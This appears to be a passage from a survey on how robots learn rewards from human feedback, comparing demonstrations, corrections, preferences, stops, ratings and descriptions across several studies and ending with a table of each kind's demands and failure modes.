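| Method | The six interactions |
|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's | Two demonstrations, two corrections, two preferences |
| Cloning | Six demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Six demonstrations |
| The method that Ibarz and colleagues developed for Atari | Two demonstrations, four preferences |

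Participants could have given corrections in the cloning and inverse reinforcement learning conditions, but the robot was so far off after two demonstrations that they kept demonstrating the whole task. The new method performed significantly better than the last two methods in the table on all three tasks, and significantly better than cloning on one of them. Participants rated it the best learner, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach or significantly favour giving several kinds of feedback over repeating one.

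This study can't show whether the mix of feedback caused the improvement, because the learning algorithm changed too. Six interactions are also very few for the two methods that use reinforcement learning. Those methods took over 15 minutes to teach and train, compared with about 10 for the others, and the difference in time may have affected people's ratings.

Another simulation shows how extra feedback can do harm. Five hundred simulated teachers each gave one demonstration and ten preferences. Their rewards depended on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Given all three features, DemPref beat the neural network, which had none. But when one was missing, DemPref fitted every answer using only the other two, so its behaviour got worse as the preferences accumulated and the neural network ended up ahead.

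The same pattern appeared with corrections. Mehta and Losey compared their network with coactive learning and with FERL, which learns a missing feature from traces. With all features available, the network did as well as these methods or worse. With a feature missing, it did better than FERL on all three tasks and better than coactive learning on two. Each method received 20 demonstrations and corrections, but FERL had the advantage of ten additional traces for every missing feature.

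### Choosing where to teach

So far, the robot has chosen what to ask about in one setting, but it can't learn some of the teacher's preferences from a given desk. If there is no laptop, every path has zero exposure, so no feedback of any kind can reveal how much the teacher cares about exposure.

Even the desk with the laptop shows only that a careful teacher's exposure weight is above 0.8, assuming she never errs. On a second desk, avoiding the laptop adds 1.5 to the path's length and removes 1 unit of exposure. She would still take the detour, so the weight must be above 1.5. On a third desk, she would refuse the detour because it adds 2.5, so the weight must be below 2.5.

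Larian and colleagues (July 2026) prove a general version of the first case. If a second environment allows feature differences that the first cannot produce, even unlimited feedback in the first leaves some rewards that feedback in the second would rule out. Their algorithm therefore chooses environments before feedback. It lists every inequality that feedback in any available environment could impose on the weights. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, then picks pieces of feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

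The algorithm was tested on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, ten of which were kept for testing. With the same number of queries, feedback chosen by the algorithm led to zero or nearly zero loss of reward in the unseen layouts, while feedback spread at random left clear losses. With demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 layouts in one world and 5.5 in the other. With emergency stops, it needed 5.8 and 12.0, because a stop only provides information about the path the robot was on.

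The study also shows that a ranking of feedback kinds can depend on how the questions are chosen. In its earlier analysis, stops were the least informative kind. In a world with lava, however, randomly chosen stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. Most stops happened just before the robot entered the lava, the most important thing to learn about, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they crossed.

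These results assume a teacher who never makes mistakes. She must also know her exact reward weights and how every layout works, since the algorithm uses both to choose the lessons. The results are therefore most useful to a designer who can set up practice scenes. A robot in a home would have to choose scenes from its own uncertain estimate of the reward, and the teacher would have to move furniture to create them.

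### Six kinds compared on equal numbers

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* is the broadest comparison. It covers ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with an arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three with driving tasks. A program generated 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback per environment, mostly about segments of up to 50 steps.

| Kind | What the program supplied |
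|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment |
| Comparison | The better of two segments |
| Demonstration | A segment by a skilled policy |
| Correction | A skilled policy's better version of a given segment |
| Description | A score for a cluster of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

The team trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and then a policy on each reward model. With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked better on the swimming robot. Comparisons, the standard choice in much of the field, had no overall advantage. In some environments, including the swimming robot and a four-legged one, every kind of feedback produced policies that did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

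A reward model that closely matched the true reward did not always produce a good policy. On the four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true one, but the policies were poor. On the humanoid, the correlation was low for some kinds of feedback, especially demonstrations, but the policies were nearly as good as the expert's. Studies that rank kinds of feedback only by how accurate the reward model is could therefore get the order wrong.

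To compare the effect of errors, the team used a single noise setting for all kinds of feedback. For most kinds, the noise disturbed the underlying rewards, so comparisons between similar segments were the most likely to flip; for demonstrations, it disturbed the recorded states and actions. Noise affected descriptions least, while the reward models from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the model from learning too much from tiny differences.

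The study used the same number of items for each kind of feedback, but the items did not contain the same amount of information. The 10,000 clusters summarise about 500,000 steps, so each description gives the average true reward of roughly 50 steps. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so it is not surprising that descriptions did well. Descriptions are also the hardest kind of feedback to collect from people, who would have to score an averaged set of joint angles, speeds and motor commands.

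The human effort required also differed. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors needed, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours, and nobody would give 10,000 demonstrations in that time. When the team reduced the number of items, comparisons still worked relatively well, but ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. This may be partly an artefact, because the team still took the rating scale and the clusters from the full dataset. The study with slippery controls also showed that equal noise in a program does not mean equal error in people.

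The team also combined the six reward models, either by averaging their scores or by giving more weight to models that were more certain. On one running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combinations did better without corrections, the weakest kind there. A plain average gives a bad reward model as much weight as a good one, whereas multiplying likelihoods gives unreliable feedback little influence if its β is suitably low.

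### What each kind asks of the teacher

All these comparisons counted pieces of feedback, and none gave people the same amount of time with each kind. A fairer test would give them equal time and use the same task and learning algorithm, a β fitted to each kind, and equally well-chosen questions. Even then, the ranking of the kinds would probably change with the teacher's skill and with what the robot already knows. The table lists what a designer has to weigh.

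| Kind | What it demands of the teacher | What it reveals | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performing the whole task, often through an awkward interface | A complete path that she considers good | She can't show what she wants, or doesn't act as she would like the robot to act |
| Correction by hand | Standing within reach and pushing at the right moment | Which way to change the motion | The push changes other features too, or the robot lacks the feature she cares about |
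| Correction in words | Naming what is wrong | Which feature matters | The words rarely specify how much it matters |
| Takeover | Constant attention and skill at the controls | How to recover from the learner's own mistakes | She reacts late, or the learner copies recoveries without learning to avoid the need for them |
| Preference | Watching two attempts and choosing one | Which is better, even if she could perform neither | The attempts look alike, or the difference doesn't show on video |
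| Rating or success label | Watching one attempt and keeping to a steady standard | How good the attempt was | Her standard shifts, or a single label hides what went wrong |
| Stop button | Watching and reacting in time | That stopping was better than going on | It doesn't show what she wanted instead, and silence misleads if she wasn't watching |
| Improved reference trajectory | Finding or making a slightly better version | A direction of improvement | The learner treats the improved version as the best possible one |
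| Feature trace | Working out what the robot lacks and moving the arm to show it | A missing feature | Two features change together, or the feature is hard to show by moving the arm |
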